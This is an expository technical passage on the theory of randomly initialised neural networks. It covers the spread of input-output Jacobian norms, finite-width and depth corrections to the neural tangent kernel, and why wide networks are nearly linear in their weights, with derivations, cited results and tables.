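Since β is a sum of reciprocals, one narrow layer can contribute more than all the others together. Four layers of width 1,000 have β = 0.02, but narrowing one of them to 10 units increases β to about 0.5.

Hanin's *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* (2018) shows that the mean square of an individual Jacobian entry doesn't depend on the hidden widths, but its fourth moment grows exponentially with this sum of their reciprocals. For Gaussian weights, his bounds put the coefficient in the exponent between ½ and 18, and the coin-flip argument gives 5 to leading order. For a fixed depth and total number of hidden units, the sum is smallest when the widths are equal. The paper also reproduces an experiment by Hanin and Rolnick on handwritten digits, in which the sum was a good predictor of how many epochs a network needed to reach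 20 percent accuracy.

### From one direction to the whole Frobenius norm

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared stretches along n₀ perpendicular input directions. Summing reduces the relative variance, compared with a single squared stretch, by less than the factor of n₀ that independent terms would give. This is because all directions pass through the same active units, and a deep product of random matrices concentrates the stretching in a few directions.

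The scatter of the full norm follows from a direct calculation, rather than a published theorem. It assumes a ReLU network with σ² = 2, Gaussian weights, zero biases and one fixed input. Let M be the Jacobian from the input to the activations of some hidden layer, and let A = MMᵀ, so that the trace of A is the squared Frobenius norm of M. The effective rank

r = (tr A)² / tr(A²)

measures how many directions carry the norm. It is 1 if there is only one such direction and m if m directions contribute equally.

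For the next layer, let wⱼ be the weights that feed unit j. The row of the new Jacobian that belongs to this unit has squared length (2/n) ξⱼqⱼ, with qⱼ = wⱼᵀAwⱼ. For fixed A, this quadratic form in Gaussian variables has mean tr A and variance 2 tr(A²), which gives

E[qⱼ²] = (tr A)² (1 + 2/r).

The layer therefore multiplies the squared norm by an average of n independent terms 2ξⱼqⱼ / tr A. Each term has mean 1 and second moment 4 · ½ · (1 + 2/r) = 2 + 4/r, so its variance is 1 + 4/r. One critical ReLU layer thus adds a relative variance of

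(1/n)(1 + 4/r).

For a single direction, r = 1 and the result is 5/n, which agrees with the theorem. If many directions contribute to the norm, only about 1/n remains, because the number of active units varies from draw to draw and affects all directions equally.

To add up the layers, we also need to know how r changes. The expected trace of the squared matrix in the next layer is

E tr(A′²) = (1 + 3/n) tr(A²) + (2/n)(tr A)².

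The last term comes from the diagonal of A′. About n/2 units are active, and each contributes a squared row length of about 2 tr A / n, so the squares of these lengths add up to about 2(tr A)²/n. Dividing by (tr A)² shows that 1/r increases by about 2/n per layer. The input directions initially have equal weight, which means r = n₀, and after l layers

1/r ≈ 1/n₀ + 2l/n.

This approximation requires a large effective rank r. A single direction always has r = 1, because its Jacobian has only one column. For 784 inputs and width 1,000, r falls from 784 to about 305 after one layer and 108 after four.

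The linear output layer has k rows and multiplies the squared norm by an average of k terms qᵢ / tr A. Each term has variance 2/r, so the layer adds a relative variance of 2/(kr). For 784 inputs, 10 outputs and four hidden layers of width 1,000, the hidden layers add 0.0041 and the output layer adds 0.0019. The total is 0.0059, which gives the squared norm a relative standard deviation of about 8 percent.

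### An exact formula for ReLU networks

The calculation can be made exact at every width by tracking two expected values. If we normalise each layer so that the expected trace stays the same, they satisfy

E(tr A′)² = (1 + 1/n) E(tr A)² + (4/n) E tr(A²)

E tr(A′²) = (2/n) E(tr A)² + (1 + 3/n) E tr(A²).

Solving these linear equations and adding the output layer gives the relative variance of ‖J‖², the squared Frobenius norm:

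⅓ (1 + 2/n₀)(1 + 2/k)(1 + 5/n)ᴸ + ⅔ (1 − 1/n₀)(1 − 1/k)(1 − 1/n)ᴸ − 1.

If the hidden layers have different widths, each power becomes a product over the layers. The two-unit network has n₀ = n = 2 and L = k = 1, so its relative variance is 6. Its squared norm has mean 2 and standard deviation 4.9, so the value of 10 in the example was not extraordinary.

The relative spreads of the squared norm for four hidden layers are:

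| Inputs and outputs | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 inputs, 10 outputs | 25% | 7.7% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 784 inputs, 1 output | 47% | 15% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| 2 inputs, 1 output | 120% | 102% | 100% | 100% |

When these percentages are small, the relative spread of the norm itself is about half as large.

With a single output, the formula simplifies to (1 + 2/n₀)(1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1. Each hidden layer contributes a factor of 1 + 5/n regardless of the number of inputs, because J has only one row and backpropagation carries a single direction back through the layers. This is why the spread at width 1,000 is twice as large with one output as with ten.

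Depth increases the spread because there are more layers and each one acts on fewer effective directions. With 784 inputs, 10 outputs and 50 layers of width 500, the effective rank falls to about 5 and the relative spread reaches 45 percent. A narrow layer has a similar effect. Reducing one of the four layers of width 1,000 to 10 units raises the spread from 8 to 39 percent.

### What remains at infinite width

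As the hidden width goes to infinity at fixed depth, the relative variance does not go to zero. The formula leaves

2/(k n₀).

The reason is the same as for the outputs. With one hidden layer, an entry of the Jacobian is

∂f/∂xᵢ = (σ/√n) Σⱼ aⱼ φ′(hⱼ) ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ.

This is again a sum of n mean-zero terms divided by √n, so it approaches a Gaussian variable instead of a fixed number. In an infinitely wide critical ReLU network of any fixed depth, all k n₀ Jacobian entries are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n₀. The squared norm is then 2/n₀ times a chi-squared variable with k n₀ degrees of freedom, so its relative variance is 2/(k n₀).

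An infinitely wide hidden layer therefore can't make the input-output norm predictable if the network has few inputs and outputs. For two inputs and one output, the squared norm has an exponential distribution with mean 2. One draw in ten is below 0.21, and one in ten is above 4.6. A digit classifier's Jacobian has 7,840 entries to average over, so its squared norm varies by only 1.6 percent in the limit. The parameter Jacobian differs because the number of its entries grows with the hidden width.

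Several theorems establish the Gaussian limit more generally. Kim and Yang (2024), in *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network*, prove that the output and its Jacobian converge jointly to a Gaussian process, as a step towards analysing training with a penalty on the Jacobian. They assume one output, no biases and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. The covariance between two derivatives follows from differentiating the NNGP kernel once in each argument:

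Cov(∂f(x)/∂xᵢ, ∂f(x′)/∂x′ⱼ) = ∂²K(x, x′)/∂xᵢ∂x′ⱼ.

For a smooth activation function, the derivative in the direction of x can have a different variance from the others. With k independent outputs, the remaining relative variance is then 2/(kr), where r is the effective rank of the covariance matrix of a single output's derivatives at x. This rank is at most n₀, and ReLU networks reach that maximum, so they have the smallest remaining relative variance for given numbers of inputs and outputs.

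In *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023) give rates of convergence to the Gaussian limit that also cover ReLU networks. For one derivative at one input, the probability of any event differs from its Gaussian value by at most a constant times 1/n. For several derivatives together, they prove an error of at most order 1/√n in the probability that the derivatives lie in a given convex set, and conjecture that the true order is 1/n.

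The constant in the joint bound grows as the number of entries to the power 65/24, an exponent that Favaro and colleagues describe as an artefact of the proof. For 7,840 entries, this factor alone exceeds 10¹⁰. The theorem proves the limit and a rate, but gives no useful guarantee for an image classifier of ordinary width.

### Jacobians between hidden layers

A Jacobian between two hidden layers of width n has n rows and n columns. Because both dimensions grow with the width, its squared Frobenius norm concentrates. Across m critical ReLU layers, the relative variance is about m/n when m is much smaller than n. For ten layers, the relative spread is 10 percent at width 1,000 and 1 percent at width 100,000. For a single direction through the same ten layers, the spread at width 1,000 is about 22 percent.

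Without an activation function, the norm concentrates much faster because the number of active units no longer varies. Each linear layer adds only 2/(nr) to the relative variance. Since r starts at n and 1/r increases by 1/n per layer, the total over m layers is about m(m + 1)/n². At width 1,000 and m = 10, the spread is 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for the ReLU network. Most of the ReLU network's spread thus comes from the random number of active units.

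### Bounds on the probability of a large deviation

A variance describes typical deviations but says little about rare ones. In *Concentration of measure for non-linear random matrices with applications to neural networks*, Adamczak (2025) proves bounds that hold at every finite width. His theorems on networks are about the matrix of hidden activations for a batch of inputs, but another result in the paper, on products of random matrices, applies to Jacobians. Let Y be a product of L independent n × n matrices whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1/n and are, for example, Gaussian. Let F be a function of Y that changes by no more than the Frobenius distance between two matrices. Then

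P(|F(Y) − median| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−c n min(t², t^(2/L))).

The constant c depends on the depth but not on the width. The function F can be the Frobenius norm or the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm of Y is typically about √n, and the bound limits its deviations to order 1/√n. Its relative deviation is therefore of order 1/n, which agrees with the calculation for linear networks. The spectral norm is of order 1 at fixed depth, so its relative deviation is at most of order 1/√n. For very large deviations, the exponent grows only like t^(2/L), so the tail becomes heavier with depth.

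The theorem also allows fixed matrices of spectral norm at most 1 between the random ones. By the coin-flip result of Hanin and Nica, a ReLU Jacobian between hidden layers has this form once the pattern of active units is fixed. Its norms therefore concentrate around a value that depends on the pattern. The theorem does not cover the variation between patterns, which is the term m/n in the variance.

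For convolutional networks, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) contains a lower bound on the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The proof first bounds the stretch of one fixed vector, then applies this to random vectors with entries ±1, whose mean squared stretch is the squared Frobenius norm. The probability that the bound fails is at most

2|G| t e^(−0.005 d_min),

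where t is the number of layers, |G| the number of positions in the image, and d_min the smallest number of channels in a layer. With ten layers and 1,024 positions, this probability drops below 1 percent only at about 2,900 channels. The lower bound itself contains a factor of 0.1 for every layer, so it excludes a collapse of the norm but doesn't show that the norm stays close to its expectation.

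### Other activation functions

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* derives the same dependence on L/n for other activation functions and notes that a single draw can behave poorly even if the initialisation is critical. The coefficient depends on the activation function. For one direction, Caesar gives the relative variance that a layer adds when the size of the incoming signal is fixed:

(1/n) (3 E[φ′⁴] / E[φ′²]² − 1).

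This is 2/n without an activation function and 5/n for ReLU. The value for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, lies between the two.

Smooth functions such as tanh have further terms because their slopes depend on the size of the preactivations, which also varies between networks. If the preactivations are large, many units move towards the flat ends of tanh, and the derivatives in all directions shrink together. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, calculated the effect for tanh and similar functions at the critical point without biases. The counterpart of the squared stretch is the variance of a derivative given the hidden layers below it. For large depth and to first order in 1/n, the relative variance of this quantity is (8/3)L/n, and its relative covariance between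 two input coordinates is (2/3)L/n.

This covariance matters for the full norm, because averaging over input directions doesn't reduce it. The corresponding values for ReLU and linear networks follow from the calculation above:

| Activation function | Relative variance in one direction | Relative covariance of two directions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2L/n | 0 |
| tanh, critical without biases | (8/3)L/n | (2/3)L/n |
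| ReLU, σ² = 2 | 5L/n | L/n |

When a critical tanh network has many inputs and outputs and L/n is small, its squared Jacobian norm has a relative variance of about (2/3)L/n, a third less than in a ReLU network of the same shape. Hanin's result is an expansion in 1/n at fixed depth, so, unlike the log-normal theorem for ReLU, it does not give the whole distribution when depth grows in proportion to width.

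For tanh networks with biases, Caesar treats the logarithm of the squared stretch as a random walk through the layers and computes its drift and variance to order 1/n. At critical weights and a bias variance of 0.05, the typical squared stretch shrinks by a factor of e^(−1.68/n) per layer. In simulations of Gaussian networks at widths 64 and 256, the drift matched the formula to within 1 to 2 percent over a wide range of signal sizes. With orthogonal weight matrices, only the activation function causes scatter, so the predicted drift is only −0.51/n.

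Backpropagated gradients have the same distribution as the forward stretch, so the drift affects training too. Caesar finds that in the median network of width 64 with critical weights, backpropagation through 96 layers shrinks the squared gradient to 8 percent of its initial size. When the weight variance is about 8/n above the infinite-width critical value, 83 percent remains.

Caesar also trained 100 networks of this width and depth on handwritten digits with each of several initialisations. Mean accuracy was 90.3 percent with the 1/n correction and 89.3 percent for the same initialisation without it, a difference within the statistical error. The usual initialisation, with weight variance 1/n and no biases, reached 71.3 percent. Most of the improvement over it therefore came from the choice of critical point and the scaling of the first layer, rather than from the correction for finite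 width.

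## From concentrated norms to a fixed neural tangent kernel at initialisation

In a critical ReLU network with two inputs and one output, the squared norm of the input-output Jacobian stays random however wide the hidden layers are. But the squared norm of the parameter Jacobian, which is the neural tangent kernel at a single input, converges to a fixed number as the width grows, even with one output.

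### The kernel as a sum over layers

Take a network with one output and write δˡ for the gradient of f with respect to the preactivations hˡ. For the output layer, δᴸ⁺¹ = 1. A weight Wᵢⱼˡ affects the output only through the preactivation hᵢˡ, so in every layer after the first

∂f/∂Wᵢⱼˡ = (σ/√n) δᵢˡ φ(hⱼˡ⁻¹).

The square of this derivative is a product of one factor that depends on i and another that depends on j. Summing over both indices therefore gives σ² times |δˡ|² times the mean squared activation of the layer below. Call that mean qˡ⁻¹, with q⁰ = |x|²/n₀ for the input. The biases of layer l add β²|δˡ|², and the whole kernel is

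Θ(x, x) = Σₗ (σ²qˡ⁻¹ + β²) |δˡ|², for l = 1, …, L + 1.

Each layer thus contributes the size of its input signal, qˡ⁻¹, multiplied by the output's squared sensitivity to that layer's preactivations, |δˡ|². For two different inputs x and x′, the mean of φ(hⱼ(x))φ(hⱼ(x′)) replaces qˡ⁻¹, and the inner product δˡ(x)·δˡ(x′) replaces |δˡ|².

In the two-unit example at x = (1, 2), the first layer has σ²q⁰ = 5 and δ¹ = (1, −2), so it contributes 5 × 5 = 25. The output layer has σ²q¹ = 9 + 1 = 10 and contributes 10 × 1 = 10. The sum is 35, as before.

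### Why one output is enough

In a wide layer, qˡ is an average over n units and concentrates for that reason. The same is true of |δˡ|². Backpropagation gives

|δˡ|² = (σ²/n) Σⱼ φ′(hⱼˡ)² (Σᵢ Wᵢⱼˡ⁺¹ δᵢˡ⁺¹)²,

and this is again an average over the n units of layer l. Its expected value is about χₗ|δˡ⁺¹|². The recursion starts at the output with the fixed number 1, so at fixed depth every |δˡ|² approaches a fixed number as n grows.

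Multiplying δ¹ by W¹ gives the input-output Jacobian, J = (σ/√n₀) (δ¹)ᵀW¹, which has only n₀ random entries. If n₀ is small, |J|² sums too few squares for their fluctuations to average out. The derivatives with respect to W¹ multiply δ¹ by the input x instead. The squares of these n·n₀ derivatives sum to (σ²/n₀)|x|²|δ¹|², which concentrates.

For critical ReLU networks without trainable biases, the coin-flip argument also gives the exact variance of the kernel. Each of the L + 1 layer terms has the same mean, 2|x|²/n₀. If two terms are s layers apart, the mean of their product, divided by the product of their means, is

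(1 + 5/n)ᴸ⁻ˢ [⅓(1 + 5/n)ˢ + ⅔(1 − 1/n)ˢ].

The first factor comes from the layers through which both terms carry a signal forwards, or both carry a gradient backwards. In the s layers between them, one term contains forward activations and the other backward gradients, and the two share weights and active units. Averaging the expression over all pairs of layers gives the kernel's second moment divided by its squared mean. The relative variance is 3/n for one hidden layer, matching the earlier calculation, and about 11L/(3n) when L is large but much smaller than n.

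With four hidden layers and one output, the relative spreads are:

| Quantity | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel Θ(x, x) | 38% | 12% | 3.7% | 0 |
| Squared norm of J, two inputs | 120% | 102% | 100% | 100% |

The number of inputs does not affect the first row.

### The limiting kernel and its recursion

Jacot and colleagues proved that the empirical kernel at initialisation converges in probability to a deterministic limit for every pair of inputs x and x′ as the hidden widths go to infinity. The theorem applies to fully connected networks of fixed depth with a Lipschitz activation function. With k outputs, the limit is a number Θ∞(x, x′) times the k by k identity matrix. The off-diagonal entries vanish because the gradients of different outputs start from independent output weights and become nearly perpendicular in a wide layer.

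A recursion over the layers gives the number Θ∞. It uses the NNGP kernel Kˡ and the corresponding average for the slopes,

K̇ˡ⁺¹(x, x′) = σ² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)],

with u and v distributed as in the recursion for the NNGP kernel. The recursion for Θ starts with Θ¹ = K¹ and continues with

Θˡ⁺¹(x, x′) = Kˡ⁺¹(x, x′) + K̇ˡ⁺¹(x, x′) Θˡ(x, x′).

The limiting kernel of the network is Θᴸ⁺¹. In each step, the term Kˡ⁺¹ is the contribution of the newest layer's own parameters, and the other term passes on the contributions of all the layers below. For a single input, K̇ˡ⁺¹ is the factor χₗ that governs the expected Jacobian norm. Unrolling the recursion gives

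Θ∞(x, x) = Σₗ Kˡ χₗ χₗ₊₁ ⋯ χ_L,

which is the layer sum from above with each average replaced by its expectation. In a critical ReLU network without biases every summand is 2|x|²/n₀, so the kernel is 2(L + 1)|x|²/n₀ and grows linearly with depth. If σ² differs from 2, it grows or shrinks exponentially, as the Jacobian norm does.

The calculation is short for one hidden layer of ReLU units. Take two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, with n₀ = 2, σ² = 2 and no biases, so that K¹ = cos θ:

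| Quantity | Formula | 0° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| K¹ | cos θ | 1 | 0 |
| K² | (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π | 1 | 1/π |
| K̇² | (π − θ)/π | 1 | ½ |
| Θ∞ = K² + K̇²K¹ | (sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ)/π | 2 | 1/π ≈ 0.32 |

The slope average K̇² is twice the probability that a random unit is active for both inputs. For any input dimension n₀ other than 2, all values except K̇² scale by 2/n₀.

Given these values, a small gradient step on an example at x changes the output at a perpendicular input x′ by about 16 percent as much as it changes the output at x. The change at x′ comes entirely from the output weights, because the first-layer gradients at the two inputs are multiples of x and x′, so their inner product is zero.

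A finite network only approximates these values. At 90 degrees, each hidden unit contributes an independent term with mean 1/π and standard deviation 0.95. With 300 units, the kernel entry therefore has mean 0.32 and standard deviation 0.055, which is 17 percent of the mean, compared with 10 percent at 0 degrees.

### From single entries to the whole kernel matrix

Training on N examples involves the kernel at every pair of examples. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) states that, for fixed training data, the whole random kernel matrix converges in probability to a deterministic one. With the data fixed, this is little more than convergence of each entry. However, *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) points out that convergence of the entries gives little control over the matrix as a whole if the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden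 units all grow together. Errors of size ε in each of the N² entries can change an eigenvalue by as much as Nε.

Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, prove a bound for the whole matrix at finite width. (EOC stands for edge of chaos, another name for critical initialisation.) Their activation functions have the form φ(s) = as + b|s|, which includes ReLU and the absolute value, and no two data points may be parallel. The width is not constant in their main theorem: hidden layer l has l²m units, where m is the width of the first. They divide the kernel matrix by N, and for ReLU the spectral norm of the difference between this matrix and its limit is then, with probability at least 1 − O(1/m), at most of order

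L (√k + log L) / √m,

times the largest squared input length and the square root of log(LN) · log m. The diagonal of the limiting kernel itself grows in proportion to L. Relative to it, the error therefore grows only logarithmically with depth.

The proof treats the factors of the layer sum one at a time. Given the layers below, each factor is an average over the units of one layer, so a standard inequality for sums of independent terms bounds its deviation. Making the bounds hold simultaneously for all layers and all pairs of inputs adds only logarithmic factors.

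One step in this argument had lacked a proof at finite width. Forward and backward passes use the same weight matrices, but the usual derivation of the limiting kernel treats the weights in the backward pass as a fresh, independent draw. This is called the gradient independence assumption, and earlier work had justified it only in the limit of infinite width. For a single input and the activation functions above, the expectation splits exactly as if the assumption were true. For two inputs whose activations have cosine similarity ρ, Terjék and González-Sánchez bound the error in one layer by

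(8/π) · b²/(a² + b²) · √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) · ‖B(x)‖ ‖B(x′)‖.

B is the matrix that carries gradients back through the layers, scaled so that its Frobenius norm is about 1, and ‖B‖ is its spectral norm. In a wide network, the Frobenius norm of B is spread over many directions, so each spectral norm is of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. The error is then of order 1/m, well below the random scatter of order 1/√m.

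Quadratic growth of the widths is a demanding condition, since a network with 100 units in its first hidden layer needs 10,000 in its tenth. The widths must grow this fast because ReLU-like networks bring the normalised activations of different inputs closer together, until they are only about 1/l apart in layer l. The inverse of this distance grows with l, and so does the error that a layer of fixed width adds to it. Terjék and González-Sánchez compared the inverse distance with its limiting value for 1,000 random pairs of handwritten digits, using networks with 32 layers and absolute-value activations. The error was the same size in every layer when the widths grew like l², increased linearly with depth when they were proportional to l, and increased quadratically when they were constant.

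With these widths, the log-variance of the squared stretch in a single direction also stays bounded. For m = 100, it is below 0.083 at any depth.

The number of examples, N, enters the bound only through a logarithm, but the network may still need to be wide compared with the data. The smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix determines how slowly the hardest combination of training errors shrinks. For one output, the N eigenvalues of the normalised matrix add up to the average diagonal entry, so the smallest is at most 1/N times that average. An error bound of order 1/√m can therefore exclude a zero eigenvalue only if m is at least of order N².

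The constants in the bound are smaller for the absolute value than for ReLU. The factor (|a| + |b|)²/(a² + b²) is 1 for the absolute value and 2 for ReLU, and a depth-independent term is four times as large for ReLU before this factor is applied. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that every network with absolute-value units has a steadier kernel.

### Corrections to the average kernel

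The bounds above describe how far one network's kernel can be from the limit. A separate question is whether the average kernel over many networks of width n equals the limit.

With one hidden layer, the kernel's mean does not depend on the width n, for any activation function and any pair of inputs, because the kernel is an average of terms whose distribution does not depend on n. From the second hidden layer on, the variance of the preactivations is random. If the next average is a nonlinear function of that variance, its mean shifts by an amount of order 1/n. For ReLU at a single input, there is no such nonlinearity, because E[φ(u)²] is proportional to the variance and E[φ′(u)²] is always ½. At two different inputs, the kernel also depends nonlinearly on the correlation between them.

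*Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025; accepted at ICML 2026) calculates such corrections systematically by expanding averages over random networks in powers of 1/n around the Gaussian limit. Physicists organise similar expansions with diagrams, each representing one term, and the paper adapts these to the kernel. It proves that the mean of Θ(x, x) has no finite-width correction for any scale-invariant activation function, meaning one with φ(cz) = cφ(z) for every positive c. Other authors had already shown this for ReLU.

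Their simulations support both parts of the result. In four-layer ReLU networks, the kernel at a single input, averaged over five million draws, equalled its infinite-width value at every width tested, while the average kernel between two different inputs approached its infinite-width value only as the width grew. For GELU, a smooth activation function, they solved the recursions numerically and compared the predicted fourth-layer kernel between two inputs with the average over 100,000 random networks. With the first correction, of order 1/n, the two agreed closely from a width of about 20.

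This agreement applies to averages. In a critical ReLU network with four hidden layers of width 100, individual kernels scatter by 38 percent around their mean, so knowing the mean accurately is not enough to predict one network's kernel. Corrections to the mean are of order 1/n and the scatter is of order 1/√n, so the scatter is usually larger in a wide network.

Guillen and colleagues also find that if the weight variance is critical at infinite width, no statistic that involves the kernel grows or shrinks exponentially with depth, at any order in 1/n. In ReLU networks of width 200 with up to 30 layers, the average kernel grew linearly at σ² = 2 and changed exponentially above and below it. This is consistent with the factor (1 + 5/n)ᴸ in the second moment, because the expansion of that factor begins 1 + 5L/n + 25L(L − 1)/(2n²), and each order in 1/n grows only polynomially with L. The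 exponential appears when one adds all the orders, which is necessary when L is comparable to n.

### When depth is comparable to width

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied this case for critical ReLU networks. The mean of Θ(x, x) is exactly proportional to the number of weight layers and does not depend on the hidden widths. The second moment behaves differently:

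E[Θ(x, x)²] / E[Θ(x, x)]² ≃ exp(5L/n).

≃ means that the two sides are equal up to constant factors that don't depend on L or n. If L/n stays fixed while both grow, the kernel does not become deterministic.

The kernel can fluctuate this much even though its mean is exact because each layer's term, divided by its mean, behaves like the squared stretch of a single direction. It is a product of L independent factors with mean 1, so its mean stays at 1 while its second moment grows exponentially with L. Adding the L + 1 terms does not average the fluctuations away, since terms from nearby layers share almost all their factors.

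The exact variance formula supplies the constant that Hanin and Nica's theorem leaves open. If L and n go to infinity with λ = L/n fixed, and the biases are not trainable, the second moment divided by the squared mean tends to

e^(5λ) [⅓ + (2/(9λ)) (1 − (1 − e^(−6λ))/(6λ))].

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, give a different formula for the same ratio when the gradients with respect to the weights dominate:

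(e^(5λ)/(2λ)) (1 − (1 − e^(−4λ))/(4λ)).

| L/n | Ratio with shared weights | Seleznova and Kutyniok's formula | Relative spread of the kernel, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 260% |
| 1 | 77 | 56 | 870% |

Seleznova and Kutyniok's formula follows if the forward and backward passes share active units but use independent weights. In a real network the passes also share weights, which adds to the fluctuations over many layers. At large λ, the formula falls below any fixed multiple of e^(5λ), which conflicts with Hanin and Nica's lower bound. At the values of λ in most practical networks the difference is small, and they found good agreement between the formula and simulations at widths of 100, 200 and 500.

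Their main result is about the initialisation. For ReLU networks in the standard parameterisation, with biases that start at zero but are trainable, they distinguish three cases:

| Weight variance | Kernel at one input when L/n is fixed | Expected relative change in the first step |
|---|---|---|
| σ² > 2 (chaotic) | fluctuations grow exponentially with L/n | goes to infinity |
| σ² = 2 (critical) | fluctuations grow exponentially with L/n, but more slowly | depends on L/n |
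| σ² < 2 (ordered) | becomes deterministic | goes to zero |

The difference between the phases comes from the biases. Changing σ² multiplies all the weight terms of a ReLU network by a common factor, which cancels in the ratio of moments. But the expected contribution of the biases, counting back from the output, is the sum 1 + a + a² + …, where a = σ²/2. In the ordered phase, only the last few layers matter in this sum, which tends to 1/(1 − a), or 10 for σ² = 1.8, while the weight terms shrink exponentially with depth. The last few layers therefore determine the kernel, which fluctuates little because it depends on only a few random factors.

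This stability has a drawback. A deep ReLU network makes the activations of all inputs nearly parallel, so the last layers have almost the same active units for every input. In the ordered phase, the kernel of a very deep network is then nearly the same for every pair of inputs. Such a kernel is predictable, but gradient descent with it mostly shifts all the outputs together and is slow to learn differences between examples.

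In networks of moderate depth, the neural tangent kernel at initialisation still fluctuates somewhat in the ordered phase, especially close to the critical point. Seleznova and Kutyniok's formulas for finite networks reproduce these fluctuations. The formulas also imply that fluctuations in the ordered phase decrease with depth if each layer is wider than the one before.

### The first training step

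Hanin and Nica also calculated how much the kernel changes in the first step of gradient descent on the squared error, with one training input. For inputs of fixed length, the expected change relative to the expected kernel, divided by the learning rate, is

≃ (L²/(n n₀)) exp(5L/n).

This is about 0.00002 with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of width 1,000, and about 0.01 with 50 layers of width 500. At fixed depth, the change goes to zero like 1/n, as it must for the kernel to stay fixed in the infinite-width limit.

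The factor 1/n₀ comes from the assumption that the input has a fixed length, which makes its entries small when n₀ is large. If the entries are of order 1, the full formula in the theorem gives (L²/n) exp(5L/n), without n₀. A step on one example is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/Θ(x, x), and Θ(x, x) grows in proportion to L, so the largest stable learning rate shrinks like 1/L. At that learning rate, the relative change is of order (L/n) exp(5L/n), so L/n controls both the randomness of the kernel and its initial movement.

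The theorem is about an average at initialisation, for one input and one step. It shows that a deep network's kernel can change by an amount comparable to its own size. Hanin and Nica leave open what happens with larger batches, pairs of different inputs, or a whole training run. They conjecture that networks with a small but nonzero L/n may be stable enough to train and still change their kernel in a way that depends on the data.

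### Infinite width first, then infinite depth

If the width goes to infinity before the depth, the kernel is deterministic at every depth, and for critical ReLU networks the recursion gives its form in very deep networks. Two inputs of equal length, scaled so that Kˡ(x, x) = 1, have an angle of about 3π/l between them in layer l. Their correlation therefore tends to 1, and the slope average K̇ is about 1 − 3/l. If Θˡ(x, x′) grows like cl, the recursion requires c = 1 − 3c, so c = ¼. The kernel at a single input grows like l. At infinite depth, the kernel between any two inputs that are not parallel is therefore a quarter of the kernel at one input, whatever the angle between them, so it contains no information about which inputs are similar.

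Tanh and sine behave better. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, studied such bounded activation functions at the critical point without biases. As the signal shrinks with depth, the units operate in the nearly linear part of the activation function, and the correlation ρ between two inputs settles at a value ρ∞ that still depends on the inputs. If the activation function's second derivative at the origin is not zero, the correlation instead converges to one of two universal values.

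The authors prove that the limiting kernel becomes proportional to this final correlation. In the simplest case, with φ′(0) = 1 and σ² = 1, the recursion shows why. At large depth, Kˡ(x, x′) is about ρ∞/(Al), where A = −φ‴(0), and the slope average is about 1 − 1/l. The kernel stops changing when the new contribution ρ∞/(Al) balances the loss Θ/l, so

Θ∞(x, x′) → ρ∞/A.

The kernel at a single input tends to ½ for tanh, where A = 2, and to 1 for the sine function, where A = 1. These limits are nonzero even though the input-output Jacobian vanishes. From early to later layers, signals shrink and gradients grow, and the two effects cancel so that every layer contributes about equally.

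How closely a finite network follows this limit depends on the distribution of its weights. With k outputs, the kernel at a pair of inputs is a k by k matrix, which in the limit is a multiple of the identity. Combette and colleagues calculate that the spread of its eigenvalues is proportional to √(kL/n) with Gaussian weights and to √(k/(nL)) with random orthogonal weights. For ten outputs, 100 layers and a width of 1,024, these expressions are about 1 and 0.01. Deeper Gaussian networks must therefore be wider to keep the spread small, whereas orthogonal networks get closer to the limit as depth increases.

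Their simulations used sine networks with a width and depth of 1,024 and between 1 and 1,024 outputs. The eigenvalue spread followed both predictions, although finite-width effects appeared with Gaussian weights once the depth approached the width. With orthogonal weights, the average eigenvalue converged to the correlation of the two inputs, but with Gaussian weights, growing fluctuations disrupted this convergence in the deeper layers.

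## Why a wide network is nearly linear in its weights

A kernel that is nearly the same in every random draw can still change once training moves the weights. An artificial network illustrates this. It has one fixed input, n hidden units with a single trainable weight wⱼ each, fixed output weights aⱼ = ±1, and an activation function that oscillates faster the wider the network is:

f = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼ), with φ(z) = sin(√n z)/√n.

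The slope of φ is cos(√n z), so the kernel is the average of cos²(√n wⱼ) over the units. At initialisation the output is close to 0 and the kernel is close to 0.5 in every draw, with a relative spread of 0.7 percent at n = 10,000. If gradient descent then raises the output to f, the kernel falls to (1 − f²)/2 in the limit of many units. Fitting a target of 0.8 therefore lowers the kernel from 0.5 to 0.18, however wide the network is.

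Like tanh, this activation function has a slope that never exceeds 1. But its second derivative reaches √n, whereas the second derivative of tanh has a fixed bound, which keeps the kernel of a wide tanh network nearly constant.

### The Hessian of the model

For one output and one input, let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to all weights and biases. This is the Hessian of the model. If θ₀ is the initial parameter vector, Taylor's theorem gives

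f(θ) = f(θ₀) + G(θ − θ₀) + ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(ξ)(θ − θ₀),

where ξ lies on the line between θ₀ and θ. The first two terms form the linearised model. As *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) points out, it is linear in the parameters but still nonlinear in the input. If the spectral norm of H is at most ε everywhere within a distance R of θ₀, the last term is at most ½εR² in that ball.

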